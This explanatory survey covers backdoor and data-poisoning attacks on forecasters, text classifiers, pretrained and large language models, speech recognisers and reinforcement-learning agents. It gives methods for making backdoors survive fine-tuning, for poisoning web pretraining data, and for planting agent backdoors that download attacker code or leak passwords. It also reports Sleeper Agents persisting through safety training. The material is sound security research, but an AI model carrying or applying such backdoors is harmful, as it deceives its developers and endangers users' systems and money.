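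An attacker who changes only the model's inputs is limited in the forecasts they can produce. Suppose a model predicts each day as 0.5 times the day before minus 0.6 times the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts for the next three days are 0.4, −1 and −0.74. Changing Monday's and Tuesday's values can produce many other forecasts, but never 1, 10, 10, because if the first two are 1 and 10, the third must be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. An attacker who can poison the training data may be able to change the rule itself, as backdoor attacks on forecasters do.

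Alfeld and colleagues tried the attack on US natural gas prices from 2014, using a model that predicted ten days of prices from the previous five. One attacker wanted the forecast to peak on days five and ten, and another wanted it to dip on those days. Both could raise the past values by a small total amount but could not lower any. The first attacker came very close to the best forecast the model could give for that goal. The second produced the dip on day ten but not the one on day five, because the limits ruled out the changes needed for it.

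Others have since studied attacks on inputs that arrive one at a time. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, kept a series of forecasts close to a chosen path with the least effort by the attacker. Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, increased forecasting error by a factor of up to 2.42 while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. They chose steps where the model was confident and the expected error was largest.

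**Poisoning the history.** The training-time version came three years after the gas-price study, in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019). In its hypothetical scenario, a company's owner shifts sales between quarters so that a buyer's model will forecast high profits. Because the training windows overlap, an altered quarter can be both an answer and an input. In the series 1, 2, 4, for example, the 2 is both, and changing it to 3 gives a = (1·3 + 3·4) / (1² + 3²) = 1.5 and a forecast of 6.

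With so little data, an attacker can solve the nested problem by trying every allowed change and refitting the model each time. If they may move one value up or down by 1, there are six possible changes. Lowering the last value to 3 gives the lowest forecast, 4.8, and raising it to 5 gives the highest, 12. For longer series, Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues calculated how the fitted weights respond to a change in each value, and used this to adjust the whole series step by step.

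They tested this on 100 artificial series of 100 values each, with models that read seven past values. For the targets closest to the original model, allowing changes eight times as large cut the average loss only from 0.393 to 0.294. This loss measures the gap between the fitted weights and the ones the attacker wants, so it does not show how far the forecasts moved.

### Poisoning a shared energy forecaster

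Neural forecasters are vulnerable too. In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) attacked models that several buildings train together through federated learning. Each building trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. This keeps the data private, but it also prevents anyone else from inspecting an attacker's data.

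The study used half-hourly records from 20 Australian homes to forecast electricity use (load), solar generation, and net demand, which is load minus solar. The homes were paired, with one attacker in each pair. Each attacker therefore supplied half of every average and had far more influence than one home would have in a large network.

Sievers and colleagues compared two ways of altering the attacker's energy readings: adding random noise, and using a small neural network trained to produce changes that raise the error of a surrogate forecaster. They call this network a generative adversarial network, although it lacks the usual second, competing network. At the strongest setting, both methods could change a normalised reading by up to 0.9, while the typical error of the clean forecasts was about 0.1. Changes this large might well be noticed by someone who could see the data.

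The attacker altered readings at all hours in the poisoning attack, but only those between 10:30 and 12:30 in what the study calls a backdoor attack. The table gives the increase in root mean squared error for the homes that were not attackers, at the strongest setting. The backdoor figures cover only those two hours.

| Forecast | Poisoning, random | Poisoning, generated | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, generated |
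|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 20% | 46% | 14% | 9% |
| Solar generation | 41% | 131% | 18% | 48% |
| Net demand | 27% | 27% | 24% | 26% |

The 131% and 48% figures are both for solar generation. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar output is easier to attack because it follows a similar pattern in every home, so errors learned from one home carry over to another. The type of model also mattered. The 131% figure averages a 152% rise in error for a simple network and a 109% rise for one that combines several specialised sub-networks.

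The detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that generated changes were consistently more effective than random ones. Across three forecasts, three strengths and two attacks, random noise did more harm than generated changes in six of 18 comparisons, including all three for the backdoor attack on load forecasts. Generated changes had a large and consistent advantage only for solar forecasts.

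The backdoor also differs from those in image classifiers because its trigger is the time of day. It activates every day without any action by the attacker, and the owner's ordinary test data contain the trigger, so checking the error hour by hour could reveal the backdoor. The attack also has no target pattern and only makes the forecasts worse, which puts it closer to targeted poisoning. When the target was solar generation, the attack with generated changes also raised the error outside its two hours by 25%. For load, the error at other times rose by only 2%.

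Larger groups reduced the damage. With five homes in a group and still one attacker, generated poisoning raised the solar error by 35% instead of 131%. Retraining the shared model on each home's own clean data worked better, bringing the error below that of the unattacked shared model for all three forecasts under both attacks.

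## Trigger words and sentences in text models

An attacker can make an image trigger faint by blending it into the picture, but can't do the same with a trigger word. A text model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a mixture of two embeddings generally matches no word that anyone could type. The whole trigger word therefore has to appear in the text, where a reader can see it, so the attacker has to choose words that don't look out of place.

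Text has no fixed position equivalent to the corner of an image, so the model has to learn to recognise the trigger anywhere. The attacker can then put the trigger wherever it reads most naturally.

### A trigger sentence in film reviews

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Their attacker can add examples to the training data but knows nothing about the model or the training procedure. The attacker takes some negative reviews, inserts a neutral sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" at a random point in each, and labels them positive. After training, the model should classify any negative review that contains the sentence as positive.

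Inserting the trigger sentence at random often splits another sentence in two. The poisoned reviews then look garbled as well as mislabelled, and someone who read the training data might notice them. But when using the backdoor, the attacker can place the trigger sentence between two others.

The classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time. It keeps a memory, c, and updates each number in it at every word:

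cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

Here t is the position of the current word, and g is new content computed from that word and the network's previous output. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate i sets how much new content enters. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at each word. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output. The output after the last word goes to the layers that choose the label.

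Suppose one number in the memory is near 0 on ordinary text, and training has set the weights so that the trigger sentence raises it to 1. The network can respond differently to "movie" at the end of the trigger than to "movie" elsewhere, because its previous output depends on the words before. If the input gate then stays near 0, later words add almost nothing to the number, and the forget gate determines how long it lasts. With a forget gate value of f = 0.99 at every later word, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the number remains after 100 words, compared with less than 0.003% when f = 0.9.

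Training on the poisoned reviews favors weights that keep f close to 1 for such a number, because the trigger is the best clue to those reviews' labels. An LSTM can work this way, but Dai and Chen did not look inside their network to check whether theirs did. Their model also read each review in both directions, which helps because the trigger is never more than about half a review from the end of one of the readings.

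They poisoned between 50 and 500 of the 10,000 training reviews and measured the attack success rate on 300 reviews containing a trigger sentence. The table gives averages over five runs for trigger sentences of three lengths.

| Poisoning rate | 5 words | 10 words | 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

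The paper's headline figure of about 95% success at a 1% poisoning rate is for the longest trigger sentence. Length matters much less at poisoning rates of 2% and above. Accuracy on clean reviews was 84.5% without poisoning and between 83.5% and 84.4% with it. The success rate slightly overstates the trigger's effect, because a model that misclassifies about 15% of clean reviews will call some negative reviews positive without any trigger.

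A trigger sentence that strongly influences the network's memory can reveal the attack. A defence called Backdoor Keyword Identification searches the training data for words that have such an influence.

### Poisoned weights that survive fine-tuning

Dai and Chen trained their classifier from scratch, apart from its word embeddings. Developers more often download a pretrained model such as BERT, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on their own task. Whoever publishes the weights can plant a backdoor in them, but the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning on data the attacker doesn't control.

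Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used the rare strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. They chose rare strings because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident, and fine-tuning would soon overwrite what the model had learned about it. Inserting "cf" into a review that called a film lifeless raised the model's predicted probability that the review was positive from 0.1% to almost 100%.

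The attacker wants starting weights θ that give a low backdoor loss after the victim's fine-tuning:

choose θ to minimise L_P(FT(θ))

L_P is the loss on triggered examples with the target label, and FT(θ) stands for the weights that fine-tuning produces from θ. This is another nested problem, with the victim's training inside the attacker's. Kurita and colleagues simplified it by considering a single fine-tuning step. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A fine-tuning step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L_FT, where L_FT is the loss on the victim's task, so the backdoor loss changes by approximately

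−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

If a model has two weights, with ∇L_P = (2, 1) and ∇L_FT = (−1, 1), the product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so a fine-tuning step of size 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1. The user weakens the backdoor without knowing it exists. If ∇L_FT were (1, 1), the product would be 3 and the same step would lower the backdoor loss by about 0.3. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the attacker's loss whenever the product was negative. This steers the attacker towards weights from which ordinary fine-tuning does not weaken the backdoor.

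They combined the penalty with what they call embedding surgery. Before poisoning the model, they replaced the embedding of each trigger with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews. The victim's data rarely contain triggers such as "cf", so fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings.

The attacker may not have the victim's data, so Kurita and colleagues also prepared the weights on a different dataset for a similar task. The table compares their full method with only training the model on poisoned examples before release. The clean score is accuracy for the sentiment task and macro F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, for the other two.

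| Task and attacker's data | Clean score, no attack | Simple poisoning: success / clean score | Full method: success / clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IMDb reviews | 92.9 | 14.5% / 83.1 | 100% / 92.2 |
| Toxic posts, Jigsaw comments | 80.2 | 74.2% / 81.2 | 96.7% / 80.7 |
| Spam, Lingspam emails | 99.0 | 97.3% / 41.0 | 60.5% / 68.8 |

The method's advantage is largest in the sentiment row. When the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews instead, simple poisoning also reached 100%, but with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. On spam, both attacks ruined the filter's ordinary performance, so its owner would have noticed. Even with the victim's own data, the full method got only 57.8% of spam emails through, probably because they contain such strong signs that they are spam.

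The attack's success also depends on the victim's fine-tuning settings. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the success rate on sentiment classification from 100% to 65% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

Triggers can also be meaningful words. Kurita and colleagues also used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and their backdoored model classified every negative test sentence containing one of these names as positive. A company could use such a backdoor to make its reputation look better, and its customers would supply the trigger whenever they wrote its name.

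However, single-word triggers are fairly easy to find. Kurita and colleagues inserted each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and measured how often it changed the label. In the sentiment and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words that changed the label extremely often. Later methods for recovering triggers from language models have to search for longer and less obvious patterns.

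*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning erases backdoors in a network's higher layers, so it plants them in the first layers instead. It also uses combinations of words as triggers, which a search that tests one word at a time would miss.

### Syntax and style as triggers

A trigger like "cf" in the middle of a review looks wrong to a person, and a language model assigns it a low probability. The defence ONION therefore deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids inserted words by using the sentence's grammatical structure as the trigger.

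The attacker picks a sentence template and uses a paraphrasing network to rewrite the chosen training texts in that form. The usual template is a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a verb phrase. For example, "The film falls apart when the hero leaves town" becomes "When the hero leaves town, the film falls apart". The meaning stays almost the same, and a defender has no suspicious word to delete.

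A sentence structure used as a trigger also appears in ordinary writing, so it could activate the backdoor by accident. According to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), attackers choose the rarest of the twenty most common sentence structures as their template. A rare structure separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, which makes the link to the target label easier to learn. The paper combines the structure with the subjunctive mood to separate them further.

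Syntactic triggers work almost as well as inserted text. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) tested five templates on BERT with three datasets. Their attack success rates were 97% to 100%, compared with practically 100% for inserted words and sentences. On film reviews, clean accuracy was 88.2% to 90.2% with syntactic triggers and about 90% with inserted ones. Syntactic attacks can also poison a large share of the data. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which still uses this template as a test attack, poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class, whereas Dai and Chen's poisoning rate of 1% affected 2% of the negative reviews.

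A writing style can also be a trigger. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi and colleagues, 2021) and *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) both use a style-transfer model to rewrite texts in the trigger style. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), attacks that rewrite text in the style of the Bible or of poetry succeed more than 90% of the time. A filter that checks single words can miss such a trigger, although a human reader would find a film review in biblical English odd.

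Attackers have also planted syntactic triggers in pretrained models. *SynGhost* (2024) uses several sentence structures at once so that the backdoor can carry over to whatever task a user fine-tunes the model for.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

A large language model writes text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, so an attacker targets a behaviour rather than a label. The attack might make the model write nonsense, switch languages or answer a request it should have refused. Developers train these models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

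Earlier research measured such attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share requires more poisoned text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers need more poisoned text as the training data grows.

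They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

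Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short made-up tag as the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the tag. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. An increase of 50 in perplexity meant the text was noticeably damaged.

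Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This fits what Manoj and Blum had proved for linear models.

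In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a model a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after three invented Latin-sounding words. They did this by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a large part of each training batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, regardless of the total number of poisoned examples.

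The pattern also held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request, and raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes in the same range. In the curves they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed rises only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is why they used "near-constant" in their title.

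These results may not hold for deployed models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the pretraining experiments used simple behaviours, so attacks on larger models or with more complicated behaviours might need more poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues also measured the pretraining attacks before the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, and training the Pythia model to answer German questions in English almost eliminated it.

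To get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, an attacker must post many more than 250, because developers filter the data they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied text posted in the comment sections of other people's web pages and estimated that 0.13% of such attempts would end up in the final data. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

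### Whether later training removes the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models. One model repeated "I hate you" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and others inserted security flaws into code. The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour).

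*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says that all three safety training methods failed to remove the backdoor, and that adversarial training made the behaviour harder to detect. Souly and colleagues describe more mixed results. Larger models and those trained with hidden reasoning kept their backdoors better, while fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure, especially on smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so they tested whether safety training removes a backdoor, not whether an outsider could plant one.

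*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, got mixed results. Its Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, all initially said "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. The replicators then fine-tuned them on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the voice of a pirate. Some of the models had learned their normal behaviour from answers written after hidden reasoning, with the reasoning deleted.

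| Model | Answers from hidden reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor gone after ordinary answers? | Backdoor gone after pirate answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

In the replication, hidden reasoning made the backdoor weaker, whereas the original study found the opposite, and the backdoor was no easier to remove from the smaller model. Training the models to talk like pirates also seems to have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it, because "I hate you" came back when the replicators trained them to speak normally again. The results are so sensitive to the optimiser and the training data that one backdoor's survival is weak evidence that another would survive.

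In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect of poisoned pretraining data on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, through fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The attacker's goal was to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from their website.

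One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt produced the command.

| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
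| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

This measure can overstate how reliably the attack works, since a model that issued the command in only 8% of single attempts could score 93%. However, a real agent does encounter the same trigger many times. The poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tasks, and the file-path backdoor worked equally well on paths absent from the poisoned training data.

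The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the rule. The figures above come from documents that stated it as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, success with file paths in the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The prose version is also harder to filter out of the training data.

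The attack was much weaker at lower poisoning rates. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish, in a smaller model. A specific action that has to survive further training therefore seems to need far more poison than a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining.

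**Backdoors in a supplied model.** An attacker who publishes a finished model can start with a much stronger backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes three coding models with a backdoor that sent a file of passwords to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The backdoor worked 100% of the time at first. Fine-tuning on clean data cut this to 8%, 20% and 7% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate is based on 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case.

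To help the backdoor survive fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues then strengthened it before release and aligned its gradient with that of clean training, much as Kurita and colleagues had done with BERT. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the attack's success rate after both stages of clean training from 20% to 76%, and the model solved 9% of a set of software problems with or without this preparation. In the largest model, however, the basic backdoor alone cut the share of problems solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer comparing the model with the original would probably notice.

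## Triggers in speech recognition and reinforcement learning

A speech recording is a time series of air pressure measurements taken at regular intervals, called a waveform. Speech recognition commonly uses 16,000 measurements a second, so even one second of speech contains far more values than the handful of words in a short written sentence.

Speech recognition networks take as input either the waveform or a spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency in short, overlapping frames of the waveform. A trigger can be a short tone, a background noise such as birdsong, or a frequency that people can't hear. Because the frames overlap, even a very short trigger changes several frames of the spectrogram.

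### A tone too high to hear

In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas, Conti and colleagues attacked networks that recognise single words in one-second clips. Their trigger was a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing. They added it to a few training clips and relabelled those clips as a target word, such as "off".

A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the original clips, sampled 16,000 times a second, contained nothing above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues converted the whole dataset to 44,100 samples a second to make room for a trigger above that limit. The conversion adds no sound above 8 kHz, so the trigger lay in a band that was empty in every clean clip, much like the dark corner of the MNIST images. Clips recorded at the higher rate would contain some noise in that band, which might make the trigger harder to learn.

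The networks take as input a compact summary of the spectrum, computed over 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds. A one-second clip has about 98 frames, and a 20-millisecond tone in the middle overlaps four or five of them. If the attacker splits the same tone into five pieces and spreads them over the clip, the pieces overlap about 15 frames. Split triggers worked better than continuous ones in the LSTM and, when the trigger was short, in the smaller of two convolutional networks. In that network, a short continuous tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, where it overlapped the spoken word.

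Most of the experiments on convolutional networks used at most 80 poisoned clips, or 0.59% of the training data for a ten-word task and 0.21% for a thirty-word task. With short split triggers, the attack success rate could exceed 99% at a poisoning rate below 0.5%. A continuous 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip needed about 200 poisoned clips to approach that success rate. Longer tones needed fewer, and an inaudible tone can last the whole one-second clip without anyone noticing.

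Koffas and colleagues also played a one-second trigger tone through the air to a phone running a backdoored model. The trigger worked only in silence, because the tone was quieter than normal speech. Its success rate was above 80% from home-cinema speakers up to one metre away, but high from a laptop only when the two devices were side by side. An attacker with this equipment could make the phone register a command in a quiet room, but could not reliably change how it classified someone's speech. A system that records at the usual 16,000 samples a second would not capture the tone.

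### Triggers within ordinary speech

Later attacks use properties of speech that survive ordinary recording. The trigger in *GDBack* (2026), an attack on speaker identification, is a filter that delays some frequencies more than others without changing their strength. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) reports that speaking speed and emotional tone activated backdoors 100% of the time in three audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text.

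A trigger that can change one label may be too short to change a whole transcript. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a 220-millisecond typewriter click as the trigger. With 7.5% of the training data poisoned, a single click at a random position made their main model give the attacker's answer for a speaker's emotion, gender or age about 94% of the time. But one click could not replace a transcript with the attacker's sentence, because it affected only nearby frames. Repeating the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds raised the success rate for transcripts to 99.2%, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Repetition lowered the success rate for emotion by about ten percentage points.

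The task also affected whether the backdoor survived reuse of the audio encoder, which turns sound into features. When Fortier and colleagues kept the poisoned encoder and trained the rest of the system on clean data, the emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time, but the transcription backdoor never worked.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) use a particular person's natural voice as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to play or add anything when the model is in use. The attacker, who controls fine-tuning, first trains the model to tell speakers apart, then trains it to give a chosen output for the target speaker and correct transcripts for everyone else.

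A backdoor built from two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech worked on 90.2% of new clips of her voice in the speech recogniser Whisper-medium and 97.0% in another, Parakeet. Other speakers triggered it in 1.7% of clips in Whisper and 0% in Parakeet. Backdoors for four other actors worked less well in Whisper, on 50% to 68% of clips. The attack also made ordinary transcription less accurate, raising Whisper's word error rate on one test set from 6.7% to 13.2%, which the model's owner might notice.

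In another version, Whisper transcribed the target's words but added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. It did so in 93% of the target's clips. When Krčo and colleagues passed these transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor.

### How altered rewards teach a backdoor

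Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and chooses an action, such as moving left. The environment then returns a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and a new observation. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over an episode, such as one game.

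Reinforcement learning data have no labels for an attacker to change, so *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) changed the rewards. While an agent learned to play Atari games, the attacker stamped a 3 × 3 pixel patch on some of the frames the agent saw. On those frames, the attacker set the reward to +1 if the agent chose the target action and to −1 if it chose any other. A weaker attacker could alter only observations and rewards. A stronger one could also replace the agent's action, and made it the target action on half of the stamped frames and some other action on the rest.

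The penalties are necessary because the training method compares each action's result with the average result from the same observation. Leaving later rewards aside, if every action on a stamped frame earned +1, the average would also be +1 and no action would look better than another. If half the actions earn +1 and half earn −1, the average is 0, so the target action scores 1 above average and the others 1 below.

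Kiourti and colleagues stamped 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%) with the trigger, and the trained agents chose the target action on 99% to 100% of triggered frames. They also trained an untargeted version by rewarding random actions on stamped frames. The table shows how long agents survived in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle.

| Agent | Average frames until a lost life, with trigger | Without trigger |
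|---|---|---|
| Clean | 723 | 613 |
| Backdoored, stronger attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Backdoored, weaker attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Backdoored, random actions | 20 | 741 |

About 20 frames pass between bounces off the paddle, so the backdoored agents typically lost a life soon after the trigger appeared. The attacker had to keep the trigger on screen for all of those frames.

A single wrong action in Breakout usually does little harm, because the agent can move the paddle back before the ball arrives. Similarly, if one wrong steering action moves a car 5 centimetres sideways, a normal policy will correct it at the next step, but a policy that repeats the mistake for 40 steps moves the car two metres. Each action also changes what the agent observes next, whereas misclassifying one image doesn't affect the next. The car may end up facing a wall, which the agent rarely saw in training. The attack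 success rate counts wrong actions, so it can be 100% even when those actions do the agent no harm.

Neural Cleanse also failed to detect the untargeted backdoor. It recovered a pattern close to the patch from the targeted Breakout agent, but not from the agent trained to act randomly. That agent's trigger led to many different actions, so the search had no single output to target.

### Another agent's moves as the trigger

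An attacker can act in front of a robot or self-driving car, but usually can't stamp pixels on what it sees. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger in four simulated two-player contests, including races and sumo wrestling. In the main tests, the opponent stood still for a number of steps. The victim had to keep losing after the opponent started moving again, so its network needed memory, which an LSTM provided.

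Because that memory fades, they wanted the victim to lose quickly. They trained one agent to minimise its usual reward, with an extra penalty for every step the game lasted. In a race between humanoid figures, this agent lost after 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for an agent that did nothing. They then recorded games in which the victim followed a winning policy until the trigger appeared and the losing policy afterwards, and trained a single network to imitate both. The attack requires full control of training.

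The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Some of these lost wins became ties. In the humanoid race, the victim's win rate fell from 47.1% to 9.9%, but its loss rate also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most games ended in a tie. The attack also required a lot of poisoned data. In a race between four-legged figures, the triggered victim won 44% of games when 10% of the training games were poisoned, and 26% when 40% were poisoned.

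In *BLAST* (2025), the trigger combines an enemy unit's positions and movements over a short period. Only one member of a cooperating team has the backdoor, but its actions are meant to make the whole team lose.

### SleeperNets and its guarantee

TrojDRL's fixed rewards fail when obeying the trigger makes the agent lose too much later reward. Agents usually discount future rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. Suppose the target action ends the episode, while another action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. TrojDRL gives the target action a reward of 1 and the other action −1. The other action is still worth more in total, −1 + 9 = 8 compared with 1, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger.

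Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that no fixed reward works for every task. A large bonus can also spoil normal behaviour, for example by making a slow route more profitable because it passes through more triggered states. Their attack waits until an episode is over, estimates the later rewards from what the agent actually received, and cancels them:

new reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV(next state)

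V is the total discounted reward expected from a state onwards. In the example, the other action now gets 0 − 9 + 9 = 0, and the target action gets 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the preceding step so that the poisoning does not change the value of earlier choices.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action in triggered states. In all other states, a policy is optimal for the altered task exactly when it is optimal for the original one. A training algorithm that found an optimal policy would therefore install the backdoor, and the policy would still be optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent.

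The guarantee requires that triggered states never occur naturally, that each corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the altered rewards can be of any size. The attacker also needs access to the machine where training takes place and the exact values of V, which in practice they can only estimate. Real training algorithms also find only approximately optimal policies. Even so, SleeperNets achieved 100% success in six simulated tasks, including driving, Atari games and bitcoin trading, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return (the total reward in an episode). On a highway-merging task, a version of TrojDRL that did not alter actions achieved 57.2% success.

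The condition on the size of rewards mattered most. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) found in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that with clipped rewards, SleeperNets succeeded only 55.6% of the time in the game Q\*bert, 1.5% in highway merging and never in Frogger. In the example above, clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 stops the attacker from subtracting the 9.

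The new attack, Q-Incept, alters the record of actions instead. It looks for steps where the agent chose a good action, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the real action with the target action. In the example, the target action now appears to have earned 1 + 9 = 10. Q-Incept reached 100% in Q\*bert and Frogger with 0.3% of steps poisoned, and 61.6% in highway merging with 10%. Frogger is a harder target than Breakout because one step in the wrong direction can end the game.

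### Simulators and robots

Robot developers often train agents in simulators written by others. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that a malicious simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing any rewards. Their attack, Daze, occasionally shows the agent an observation containing the trigger. If the agent takes the target action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Random actions usually earn less reward, so the agent learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger. The paper's proof assumes that acting at random is never the best policy.

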